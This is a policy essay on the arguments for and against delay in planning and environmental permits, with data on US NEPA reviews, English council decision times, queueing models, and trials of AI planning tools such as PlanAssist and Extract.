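People who defend delay are defending the time it gives those affected to respond, not the weeks a permit application spends untouched in a queue. They make four separate arguments, about knowledge, acceptance, rights and power. Evidence against one may not weaken another, and none of them automatically justifies the procedures governments use now.

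### What a file leaves out

The best-known version of the argument from knowledge comes from Hayek's (1945) paper against central economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which a body of experts can hold, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living from steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. This kind of knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because whoever compiles the figures has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

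The political scientist James C. Scott made a related case about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). A state that wants to tax or manage a large territory has to make it "legible", which means recording people and land in standard categories. The online magazine Cato Unbound summarises his example of states that saw forests as timber and missed the food, shelter and medicines in them. Scott's essay for the magazine, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), contrasts official place names, which help strangers find their way in many localities, with local names, which suit people who already know the area.

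Scott calls practical local knowledge *metis*. A passage quoted in Angry Bear's *Book Review and Analysis* (2025) explains it by contrasting navigation, which consists of general rules that apply on any sea, with piloting, which relies on knowledge of one harbour.

AI weakens part of this argument. Hayek's central authority needed statistics, but a language model can read thousands of letters directly, though it still cannot read what nobody has written down. In Newburyport, Massachusetts, a woman told a public meeting that Boyd Drive already flooded and that nobody had assessed how a new development would affect existing homes. Her comment appears in the minutes of planning and zoning boards around Boston collected for *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019). Almost 15% of the comments opposing new housing mentioned flooding, and many described water in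 a specific basement, yard or street.

However, neither theory directly supports public consultation. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", and in a planning case that could well be the landowner who wants to build. His reasoning counts against a planning board as much as against a computer. And if *metis* is a skill, a comment form will capture little of it. A harbour pilot uses that skill by boarding the ship and steering it, which suggests that site visits and staff who know the area may matter more than a longer comment period.

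Local knowledge can also protect local bullies. In a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong describes Flavius Apion, a landlord under the emperor Justinian whose armed retainers beat tenants who displeased him. They gained little from living on estates that the emperor's officials could not see into. Justinian had little power to intervene, because Apion also headed his bureaucracy.

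### Accepting a decision one dislikes

People who lose a case may still accept the result if they think the procedure was fair. To test this for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone about the police and the courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see those authorities as legitimate, and fair treatment mattered more than getting the result they wanted. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were in turn more likely to say they obeyed the law. Respondents considered a chance to state their case part of fair treatment.

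If the same holds for permits, a neighbour who had a real chance to object will be less inclined to sue or to campaign against the council afterwards. Avoiding those disputes would make up for some of the time consultation takes. But Tyler studied encounters with police officers and judges, and he measured obedience by asking people about their own behaviour.

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) complicates the case for consultation. Students in the experiment received a work target. Some could give their opinion before it was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, still judged it fairer than those who had no say.

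This suggests that people value being heard for its own sake. It also means that an authority can gain some acceptance by holding a hearing and ignoring it, at least until people find out. If acceptance were the only aim, a polite chatbot that collected objections and discarded them might work nearly as well as real consultation and cost less. The case for real consultation must therefore rest on more than evidence about how people feel.

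### A hearing before the harm

English judges gave a different reason for consultation and delay in *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863). Cooper had started to build a house in London, and the board said he had not given the required notice. The relevant act let the board demolish such a building, and it did so without hearing from him first. The act did not mention a hearing, but the court held that the board should have given him one. Cooper might have had an explanation, and the demolition could not be undone.

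The argument is that a person facing serious harm from a public decision has a claim to be heard while the harm can still be prevented. A later hearing might win Cooper compensation, but it could not undo the demolition of his house. The claim also belongs to him as an individual, so it does not depend on whether his evidence improves decisions on average.

The right to a fair consultation includes enough time to respond. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court endorsed four requirements. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the responses into account conscientiously. A consultation that closed after an hour would not meet these requirements even if software could read every reply in a second, because people need time to read the proposal and perhaps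 take advice.

The right to be heard does not, however, entitle everyone to every possible stage of procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments that people needed to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The court weighed how much the person stood to lose, how far more procedure would reduce the risk of error, and what that procedure would cost the government.

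### Officials who can refuse

Consultation and separate approvals also prevent any one person from deciding everything. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog post on Scott's book, quotes his four conditions for the worst disasters of state planning: the society is legible to the state, its rulers believe in redesigning it on a large scale, the state is authoritarian enough to act on that belief, and "an incapacitated civil society" cannot resist. Public hearings, courts and independent officials help prevent the last condition.

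Officials matter because leaders need people to carry out their orders. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor. But the refusals showed the public that two senior law officers thought the order was wrong, and they helped turn Congress against the president.

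Human officials in a permit office can help prevent abuses of power. Suppose a mayor wants to refuse a permit to a newspaper that has criticised him. A planning officer has to write the reasons for refusal, and if no lawful reason exists, the mayor needs an officer who is willing to invent one. The officer can decline, keep a record or alert a journalist. If a machine writes the reasons and issues the refusal, the mayor needs only someone who can change its instructions, and perhaps nobody else will learn that he asked. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole governments. People who seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI that can do their work would remove the need to persuade them.

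Designers could build an automated system to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened junior official. But that protection would depend on who can alter or replace the system. Human officials don't always refuse either. Australian civil servants spent years running Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated income averaging to claim welfare debts. Officials' ability to refuse still offers some protection, because a leader cannot know in advance which of them will use it.

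This argument supports protecting officials' independence and their power to refuse an unlawful order. It gives much less support to a neighbour's power to stop a lawful block of flats, and Bagley's objections to procedure still apply to that power.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work published the same year by the French economist Claude Henry introduced what is now called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action. Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and waiting brings a chance to learn more.

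A project might gain 100 with probability 0.6 or lose 120 with probability 0.4. Building it now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average, so an authority that had to choose today would go ahead. If a consultation costing 10 would reveal the outcome in advance, the authority could wait and build only in the good case, which would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 on average.

Consultation is less valuable when a bad project can be reversed. If the authority can undo one for a total loss of only 10, acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, and consultation is no longer worthwhile.

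| Choice | Result if the project is good | Result if it is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 100 | −120 | 12 |
| Consult first, then decide | 90 | −10 | 50 |
| Act now and undo a bad project | 100 | −10 | 56 |

With these numbers, acting first remains better as long as building and undoing a bad project costs less than 25 in total. This is the reasoning behind rules that allow faster decisions when they are easier to reverse.

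No real consultation reveals the truth every time. Let *q* be the probability that it catches a bad project, and assume for now that it never stops a good one. Consulting is then worth

60 − 48 × (1 − *q*) − 10 = 2 + 48*q*.

This exceeds the 12 from acting now only if *q* is greater than 10/48, or about 21%. If the delay costs 10, a consultation can therefore miss more than three-quarters of bad projects and still be worthwhile. If the delay cost 30, the consultation would have to catch more than 62.5% of them.

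Arrow and Fisher's original theory also assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. Permit offices cannot take this for granted, because in a consultation information arrives when somebody asks for it and somebody else answers. If a file just sits in a queue for six months, the decision is delayed and nobody learns anything. Sometimes people can learn only by building, and then a small trial may reveal more than another round of comments. Waiting can also do irreversible harm.

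Nobody has measured *q* directly, but some evidence bears on it. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment on United States federal environmental decisions under NEPA* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 environmental impact statements from a 22-year period and found that public comments led to substantive changes in the decision in 62% of cases. Agencies altered the alternatives they were considering in 78 cases and credited public comments for the change in 69 of them. They switched to a new preferred alternative much less often.

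That 62% is not comparable with the 21% threshold. A new road route or an extra measure to protect a river may be a real improvement without having prevented a disaster, and some of the changes may have made good projects worse. The finding does show that agencies use comments at least some of the time. It is also a reason for concern about the US agencies that have made draft statements optional. Clean Air Task Force's *Rolling Back NEPA Puts Clean Energy Progress and Public Trust at Risk* (2025) criticises that change on the ground that comments on drafts often change decisions.

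Results for federal regulations are less encouraging. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports Stuart Shapiro's finding that comments asking only for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time. Comments about the substance of a rule succeeded significantly less often.

### Who takes part, and whom delay helps

A strong reply from supporters of faster decisions is that the people who take part in consultations do not resemble the public and mostly want to stop projects. Einstein and colleagues tested both claims in 97 cities and towns around Boston. They recorded every comment on proposals to build more than one home at planning and zoning meetings between 2015 and 2017, then matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the voter register.

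Speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other registered voters. Women made up 43% of speakers and 51% of the other voters. Speakers had also voted in about half of elections, nearly twice the rate of the other voters. In the one town where the researchers checked home ownership, renters were 39% of the population but only 22% of those who spoke.

Commenters differed from the public more in their opinions than in their ages. Of the comments, 63% opposed the new housing, 14.6% supported it and the rest were neutral. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. In Cambridge, 80% of voters backed the law, but only 40% of comments supported new homes. The comparison isn't perfect, because a person can support a housing law and still oppose a badly designed block. The sample also leaves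 out projects that complied with local zoning and needed no hearing. But these limitations seem unlikely to fully explain a gap of about 40 percentage points.

A more balanced mix of ages and sexes would not close the gap either. Among people who attended, older speakers and men were no more likely than others to oppose housing. Einstein and colleagues instead point to incentives. The drawbacks of a new building fall on a few neighbours who can foresee them, while the benefits are spread thinly across a region, and some of the people who would live there cannot yet vote in the town.

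California shows a similar, somewhat milder skew. Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 cities for *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*. About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a meeting in a given year. About 62% of speakers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other registered voters, and 74% owned their homes, compared with 70%. When cities ended remote participation after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the makeup of the group did not clearly change. Making attendance easier is therefore unlikely to correct the skew by itself.

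Delay then gives these speakers more influence than their arguments might justify. One planning board member told Einstein and colleagues that she would not usually reject a project because of public opposition, "but would slow it down a lot". In Cambridge, neighbours opposed turning an abandoned warehouse into four homes. The developer came back three months later with parking and engineering studies and a new plan for three homes, with twice as many parking spaces per home. In Worcester, a poorer city, a developer cut a proposal from 36 flats to 24 after objections, met the same opposition at the next meeting and gave up. Delay and extra demands were enough for the objectors, who did not need to prove that the flats would do more harm than good.

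The value-of-waiting example can take this into account. Let *f* be the probability that a consultation stops a good project. Consulting now beats acting at once only if

48*q* − 60*f* > 10.

If the consultation stops one good project in five, it has to stop about 46% of bad ones to be worthwhile, rather than 21%. If objectors fight good and bad projects equally hard, so that *q* and *f* are the same, consultation is never worthwhile, however often they win. It has to stop a larger share of bad projects than of good ones.

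### What the reply leaves standing

Among the arguments for consultation, the right to be heard before being harmed holds up best because it does not depend on who else attends. A tenant whose windows would be darkened by a new block has a claim to a hearing even if every other speaker is a retired homeowner. That claim gives the tenant a right to speak but not to stop the block. The present system does not always honour even this right. In many Massachusetts communities, notices go by post to the owners of neighbouring property, so a tenant may never hear of the proposal.

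Consultation can still provide some local knowledge when the people who take part are unrepresentative. A self-interested witness may be right about where water collects, and an official can check. Whether a point is true matters more here than how many people make it. US environmental reviews already work somewhat like this. An agency must respond to each of the issues in a single letter, according to *Public Comments*, a guide from the American environmental group PEER. Mass campaigns achieve less than their size suggests. In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied more than 1,000 of them at the EPA and found a limited procedural response but no substantive one. An unrepresentative set of speakers still leaves gaps. If few renters attend, the board learns little about what renters know, and officials would have to ask them.

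The argument from acceptance is weakened most. Tyler's findings may well apply to the applicant and the nearest neighbours, but nearly everyone else in the city takes no part in the consultation. People who could not find a home there have little reason to consider the procedure fair just because officials listened carefully to existing residents.

Spreading power remains a good reason to keep independent officials, written reasons and courts, but a weak reason to give more influence to the meetings that Einstein and colleagues studied, where a small group often did nearly all the talking. Einstein and colleagues do not recommend returning control to developers or appointed boards, which they do not expect to be more representative or to produce cheaper housing.

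These arguments support some procedures, but not every current one. A hearing needs to happen before any irreversible harm, include the people it would affect, and end on a fixed date. England's 21-day comment period for house extensions meets these conditions fairly well, since neighbours can comment but cannot prolong the period by continuing to object. A zoning board that keeps postponing its decision because the neighbours are still unhappy is much harder to defend.

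## What causes the delay: paperwork, queues, law or conflict

AI can shorten a wait only where the wait comes from work that AI can do. Work usually takes up only a small part of the total time.

| Cause of delay | Example | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | An officer reads the file and writes a report | Faster work, with or without AI |
| Queues | The file waits while the officer deals with other cases | More capacity or fewer applications |
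| Fixed legal periods | England's 21 days for comments | A change in the law |
| Missing information | The applicant has not sent a flood study | Clearer requirements and earlier checks, perhaps by AI |
| Conflict | Opponents sue, or politicians disagree | A compromise, or less power to object |

These causes can overlap. If an officer reads a file while the comment period is still running, reading it faster does not bring the decision forward. One cause can also produce another, as when an agency that fears a lawsuit writes a longer report. Official statistics rarely separate the causes, so researchers have had to infer them.

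### How long impact statements take

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements that US federal agencies finished in those years. For statements finished in 2024, the median time from the notice of intent to the final document was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41% of the 2024 statements took two years or less, the limit Congress set in 2023. A few reviews took far longer than the rest, including 15 that lasted between 13 and 14 years.

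AI probably had little to do with the improvement. The main federal tools for searching old reviews and sorting public comments were still in beta testing in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI*. The council credits changes to the law and investment in permitting, but says that measuring the effect of recent reforms requires more time or better statistical analysis.

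The figures also don't separate time spent working on a review from time when it was paused within the 2.2 years. Agencies have not consistently recorded pauses, so a year's pause because an applicant lost its funding looks the same as a year of extra analysis. The council lists agencies, applicants, Congress and public controversy among the possible reasons for a pause.

The data isolate one period after the analysis was over, the wait between the final impact statement and the decision. The council's rules generally required agencies to wait at least 30 days after publishing the statement, but the median wait was 2.8 months. The council concluded that something other than its own rules was holding up these decisions. A tool that drafts impact statements would not have helped, because the agencies had already written them.

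### The same law at different speeds

The US Forest Service keeps unusually complete records, including those of the shorter reviews that most studies leave out. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022), in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, analysed 41,194 Forest Service decisions from 2004 to 2020. The median review took 112 days for a categorical exclusion, 445 for an environmental assessment and about 1,007 for an environmental impact statement.

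More demanding reviews usually take longer, but the times overlap a good deal. About 11% of categorical exclusions, the lightest kind of review, took longer than the median environmental assessment, and 13% of impact statements took less time than that median.

Ruple and colleagues built a statistical model to predict how long a review would take from its type, its starting year, the region and the activities involved, such as logging or drilling. The model explained only 25% of the variation in review times, and the type of review accounted for most of that. Moving a project to a lighter review would therefore save time on average, but any particular project might still be slow.

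The model leaves the other 75% unexplained. Some of it may come from differences between projects that were measured only roughly, such as how controversial they were. The paper uses government audits and other studies to identify likely causes: unstable budgets, staff turnover, late information from applicants and the demands of other laws.

Land exchanges, in which the Forest Service swaps one piece of land for another, can be slow even when they need little environmental review. Of 93 exchanges studied that needed only a categorical exclusion, 37% took longer than the median environmental assessment. Federal auditors reported that the agencies handling land exchanges lacked staff and qualified appraisers and gave priority to other work. Software that drafts the review does little to speed up an exchange that is waiting for an appraiser.

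Forest Service offices also work at very different speeds under the same national law. *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, 2020) studied 33,976 decisions from an earlier version of the same records. The Ozark-St. Francis National Forest typically finished a categorical exclusion in under three months, while the Lake Tahoe unit took more than a year. The law alone cannot explain this gap, though some offices may have had harder cases, and a fast office may have consulted people less.

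Fleischman and colleagues blame a lack of money and staff. Firefighting took 51% of the agency's funding in 2014, up from 17% in 1995. In 2011 the agency had one employee with the expertise to manage 967 leases for communication towers. The annual number of new reviews fell by more than half over the period they studied, which they saw as a sign that the agency could no longer afford routine work.

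By contrast, Morgan, Niccolucci and Berg (2021), in *Response to the journal of forestry article*, found from budget data that funding for the work behind these reviews had been flat or rising. *Implementing the National Environmental Policy Act on National Forests* adds that the agency sold more timber and restored more habitat as the number of reviews fell, although it replanted less forest.

An agency can lose experienced specialists even when its budget is steady, so this reply weakens the staffing explanation but does not refute it. The Forest Service records do not show how many staff worked on each review. Comparing staff numbers with review speed, office by office, would be a much better test.

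The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, says environmental reviews are rarely the primary cause of delay over a project's whole life. The Forest Service evidence is consistent with that for most small projects. It supports the claim less well for the few large projects, which end up in court most often.

### How often opponents sue, and what it costs

Opponents took fewer than 1% of the Forest Service decisions in Fleischman's data to court, but they challenged 12% of the impact statements. The agency won 67% of the cases that had ended, lost 21% and settled the rest. Renewable energy projects face lawsuits more often. According to Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, opponents filed lawsuits against a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects with completed impact statements. They nearly always sued after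 the agency's decision.

The lawsuits can last longer than many reviews. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) estimates that a typical case takes at least a year in district court and two or more if it is appealed. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, from IFP, a think tank that wants faster permitting, reports that agencies win about 80% of cases over impact statements. Even when they win, the median time from approval to the final ruling is nearly two years.

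Lawsuits can delay even small projects for years. Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* describes a Forest Service project that had passed an environmental assessment with a finding of no significant impact. In September 2013, an environmental group sued, arguing that the agency had not properly considered the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. The initial lawsuit lasted three and a half years.

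Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, which examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022, gives a much higher estimate, an average delay of 4.2 years for each challenged project. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, says the study has "fundamental flaws" that make much of its information useless. One clear reason for caution is that cases that reach an appeals court have usually been through a lower court already, so they last longer than the average lawsuit. A lawsuit also does not stop a project unless a judge orders a halt, though a developer may choose to wait.

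If each lawsuit delays a project by two years and opponents challenge 12% of impact statements, the direct delay averages roughly three months per statement. At the 50% rate for wind projects, the average is a year. Most projects lose no time to lawsuits, so the delay is concentrated in the few that lose years.

The calculation leaves out what agencies do to avoid being sued. Fleischman and colleagues cite a survey of Forest Service team leaders, who chose between a shorter assessment and a full impact statement based mainly on the risk of controversy and lawsuits, and less on the likely environmental harm. Some paperwork is therefore a response to conflict. AI could speed up the drafting, but an agency worried about lawsuits might use the time saved to write an even longer document.

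### Late decisions in England

English figures show how often councils miss the legal deadline, but they say less about why. *Planning applications in England* (2026), MHCLG's quarterly statistics, gives these results for January to March 2026:

| Type of application | Legal period | Decided within it | Decided within it or an agreed extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 13 weeks | 19% | 91% |
| Minor | 8 weeks | 38% | 87% |
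| Other, including house extensions | 8 weeks | 56% | 90% |

Most decisions on major schemes that count as on time do so because of an extension or similar agreement. Councils have a reason to seek these agreements, because the government can step in when a council decides too few applications on time. *Update on Planning Practice Guidance* (2026) tells councils to ask for an extension when they genuinely need longer. A council may need longer because it is behind with its work or because the applicant is redrawing the plans, so the number of extensions doesn't show how much delay comes from queues and how much from missing information.

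As in the Forest Service, local offices differ widely. Even leaving out extreme cases, councils decided between 0% and 89% of minor applications within the eight-week legal limit. They all work under the same national rules, so local staffing, politics and the mix of applications must matter too.

When a backlog is roughly steady, the average time a case spends in it equals the number of cases waiting divided by the rate at which new ones arrive (Little's law). English councils had 114,600 applications on hand at the end of March 2026 and had received 315,900 over the previous year, so the average was about 19 weeks. A few large schemes that stay open for years may raise that average, but officers could not plausibly be working on a typical application for more than a small part of 19 weeks.

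### Cutting procedure without AI

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has cut procedure without waiting for AI. Soraghan (2026), in *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, reports that the Department of the Interior announced a plan to finish impact statements, which had usually taken about two years, within about a month. In May 2025 the department completed an environmental assessment in 14 days. Agencies have often saved time by leaving out public comment.

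A government can therefore shorten the review stage sharply by choosing to do less, without using software to speed up the reading. But agencies that skip public comment lose information that, as Stava and colleagues found, often changes decisions, and this loss is harder to see than the time saved.

Officials saved some of the time after the environmental reviews had ended. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decides whether companies may build gas pipelines between states. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, found that the time between the end of the commission's environmental review and its approval of a pipeline fell from 178 days under President Biden to 102 in 2025. This wait had grown considerably under Biden, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. Even so, officials removed months of delay without using AI or shortening the review.

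Alex Herrgott, who runs a group that helps companies obtain permits, told Soraghan that projects were reaching the draft statement 30% to 50% faster. He also said that agencies used to ask companies for months of studies before publishing the notice of intent, a delay that official timings leave out because they start with the notice. Doing reviews in parallel saved time too. Two agencies often have to study a project's effects on salmon, which live in both rivers and the sea, and doing both studies at once saved one project eight months.

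Herrgott's group campaigns for faster permits, and his figures come from developers. Ted Boling, a lawyer who worked on permitting in government for decades, said the government had not released enough solid data to tell whether the whole process was faster.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County* helps the administration by making lawsuits harder to win, because a judge may leave an approval in place even if the impact statement has flaws. That could save years for sound projects, but it also removes some of the protection against bad ones.

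Opponents have kept suing. In December 2025 two environmental groups sued the Interior Department over nine mining, oil and gas projects it had reviewed without public comment. Boling expects the lack of comments to hurt agencies in court, because opponents can raise problems that nobody had warned the agencies about. So far the courts have mostly sided with agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* counted only three decisions cancelling an agency's action since *Seven County*. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counted 32 appeals court rulings in 2025, compared with a yearly average of 23, and agencies won 71% of the 32.

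Those 32 rulings provide little evidence about the new procedures, because appeals take so long that most of the cases must have begun under the old ones. Results for 14-day and 28-day reviews will become available over the next few years.

The administration has also used its powers to block wind projects while speeding up fossil fuel projects. The dispute over wind then delayed talks in Congress on a permitting law for more than two months. A faster review would not help a wind developer whose project is blocked for political reasons.

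### What faster work saves directly

A simple formula gives the direct effect of speeding up part of a process. Let *p* be the share of the elapsed time that a tool affects, and let *s* be how many times faster that part becomes. Then

new time = old time × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The term (1 − *p*) is the part that the tool leaves unchanged, and *p*/*s* is what remains of the part it speeds up. In computing, this is called Amdahl's law.

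Take a house extension that a council decides in exactly 56 days, and assume that assessing it accounts for 3 of them. Then *p* is 3/56, or about 5%. Now suppose AI cuts the assessment time by 58%, the saving reported in a trial that the next section examines. The assessment takes 42% as long as before, so *s* is about 2.4, and the new total is

56 × (53/56 + 3/56 × 0.42) = 54.3 days.

The household waits less than two days fewer. Even a tool that assessed the application instantly would save only three.

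The result depends heavily on *p*, the share of review time that AI speeds up. If searching, sorting comments and drafting take up 40% of a 26-month federal review, and AI doubles the speed of all three, the review would take 20.8 months, about five months less. The 40% is an assumption, and the true figure cannot be calculated from the federal data on impact statements because agencies did not track pauses in their reviews.

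### What faster work does to a queue

The formula understates the gain when many cases wait for the same officer, because time saved on one file also shortens the wait for those behind it. The standard model of a queue with one server gives

average time in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals),

where capacity is the number of cases that the officer could finish in a week and arrivals is the average number that come in. The time in the system includes both the wait and the work.

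| Capacity (cases a week) | Arrivals (cases a week) | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 week |
| 12 | 9 | One-third of a week |
| 12 | 11.5 | 2 weeks |

An officer who can handle 10 cases in a 40-hour week spends an average of four hours on each. The average case spends a full week in the system, so it is waiting for 36 of those 40 office hours. If the officer saved 40 minutes per case, capacity would rise to 12 cases a week and the average time in the system would fall by nearly 27 office hours. If assessment made up about 70 minutes of the original four hours, cutting assessment time by 58% would save those 40 minutes.

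This gain can easily disappear. In the last row of the table, arrivals rise to 11.5 a week, perhaps because applicants use AI to prepare more applications, and cases take twice as long as they did before the officer had the tool. A manager could also undo the gain by cutting staff. If a team that can handle 12 cases a week loses a sixth of its staff, its capacity falls back to 10 and the wait returns to a week.

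The model assumes that one officer handles one case at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average and that handling times vary randomly, with many short cases and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Capacity must exceed arrivals, or the queue grows without limit and the formula does not apply. Real planning teams have several officers, put urgent cases first and may work overtime when the backlog grows, so the exact numbers will not apply to them. But in these teams too, a small change in capacity or demand can greatly change the wait when the office is nearly full.

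Recent English figures suggest that queues may not explain all of the delay. Councils received 5% fewer applications in the year to March 2026 than in the year before. If their capacity had stayed the same and queues caused most of the delay, decisions should have become noticeably faster. But in the first quarter of 2026, councils decided the same share of major applications within the legal period as a year earlier, and slightly smaller shares of minor and other applications. Either councils also lost capacity, or much of the wait was for applicants, consultees and legal agreements. A council could find out by recording each day whose action each open file is waiting for.

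## Trials of AI in permit decisions

Most published results for AI permit tools measure working time rather than the elapsed time that applicants care about. The results also come mainly from the governments and companies that built or bought the tools. Honolulu is a partial exception, because a local news organisation did its own analysis of how long permits took.

### PlanAssist and the 58% figure

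The planning prototype that MHCLG began testing in May 2026 is now called PlanAssist (formerly Augmented Planning Decisions). Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty are developing it under an £8.2 million contract, according to the UK government's June 2026 press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. MHCLG asked bidders to build a working prototype before it chose a winner, and planners helped assess the entries.

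OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, an article on a Spanish news site, describes how the tool works. It first checks that the applicant has sent all the required documents and drawings. It then looks for constraints on the site, such as orders protecting trees, compares the proposal with local and national policies, and searches for earlier objections from neighbours. Finally, it drafts a referenced report that the officer can edit.

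The report also recommends an outcome, which Faculty's *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* lists as accept, accept with conditions or decline. The officer can click on each part of the analysis to see the information behind it, and can change or overrule the recommendation. This is still decision support, but the officer starts from a complete argument for one result instead of a set of documents.

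*Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, a Google DeepMind announcement (Larter and Thacker, 2026), reports that the tool reduces assessment times for householder applications by "up to 58%". The figure comes from the first three councils, Barnet, Camden and Dorset. OKdiario points out that the company gives 58% as a maximum in one paragraph and as an average in another. If it is the maximum, the typical saving could be much smaller.

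OKdiario reports that neither the government nor the company has disclosed how many applications the trial covered, how they measured the saving or how many mistakes the system made, and that nobody has published an independent evaluation. The company says officers approved more than 70% of the reports unchanged, but their approval doesn't show that the reports were correct.

Without those details, it is hard to know what the 58% includes. Suppose an assessment takes 100 minutes unaided and is recorded as 42 with PlanAssist. If the officer spends another 20 minutes checking references and that time isn't counted, the real saving is 38%.

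The significance of PlanAssist's 58% time saving also depends on which software it was compared with. MHCLG's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025) reported a 40% time saving from PlanX and the Back Office Planning System, newer planning software that councils including Barnet and Camden piloted before PlanAssist existed. If the PlanAssist trial compared the tool with older systems, councils might get much of the same benefit from ordinary software. A further 58% would be more impressive if the officers were already using the newer software.

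The saving may also free up less of officers' time than the government's figures suggest. MHCLG has described householder and similar applications as around 70% of a planning officer's workload, but the June press release describes householder applications as nearly 70% of all applications. A loft conversion normally takes far less work than a housing estate, so householder cases probably account for a smaller share of officers' hours than of applications.

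None of these figures shows that households received decisions sooner, and the four-week decision is still a target. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), a guide by the architecture firm Urbanist Architecture, points out that the 58% figure measures officers' work on the assessment, not the days between application and decision.

### Turning old records into data

Officers and PlanAssist can check a site's constraints only after someone has found them, and many are recorded in scanned documents and old maps. Every English council can now use Extract, which handles three kinds of record: conservation areas, tree preservation orders, and Article 4 directions (which remove some of the usual rights to build without applying for permission).

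An officer uploads a scan or PDF. Extract reads the text, including handwritten notes, finds the boundaries drawn on the map and places them at the right location on a digital map. The officer then checks and corrects the result before exporting it to the council's systems and a national database.

The UK government has announced different speeds for digitising planning records with AI. Its *Experimental AI could help councils meet housing targets by digitising records* reported 40 seconds a document in early testing, compared with one to two hours by hand. Its *PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* (2025) reported three minutes in trials at three councils. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) reports two minutes, but only for some types of document.

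A cut from two hours to two minutes would save 98% of the time. But according to the June 2026 press release, the average council is expected to save only about 255 hours on work that used to take more than 500, or roughly half. Checking probably explains much of the difference. MHCLG says the data needed only minor edits in about two-thirds of cases, which implies that the rest needed more. The 255-hour figure is a projection from trials at 20 councils, so it does not measure what councils have saved since the launch.

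There is more evidence for Extract than for PlanAssist. The government's Incubator for AI has published an evaluation report, although the same team built the tool. An official in Stoke-on-Trent said the data his council extracted was 100% accurate, but acknowledged that the sample was small. By mid-June 2026, 50 councils were using Extract, and it had processed more than 1,000 documents, most of them tree preservation orders.

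Digital records could save officers useful working time, but the saving per application would be modest. Officers in England spend an estimated 250,000 hours a year checking old documents by hand, or about 43 minutes for each of about 350,000 applications. Even if digital records saved all of that time, applicants would notice only a shorter queue. But a council has to digitise each record only once, and every later application for that site can benefit.

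If Extract misses a protected tree and the officer doesn't notice, the tree will be absent from every search that relies on the new data. Urbanist Architecture therefore warns that a restriction may exist even if the data has no entry for it. A test of Extract should count missed restrictions separately from spelling mistakes and slightly misplaced boundaries, because one missed restriction could lead to a wrong permit.

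### Drafting impact statements in the United States

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the US national laboratory behind PermitAI, has tested whether AI can write parts of an environmental impact statement. It designed the test, DraftNEPABench, with OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). Nineteen experts prepared 102 drafting tasks from published impact statements. These statements came from 18 agencies according to OpenAI, but 19 according to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

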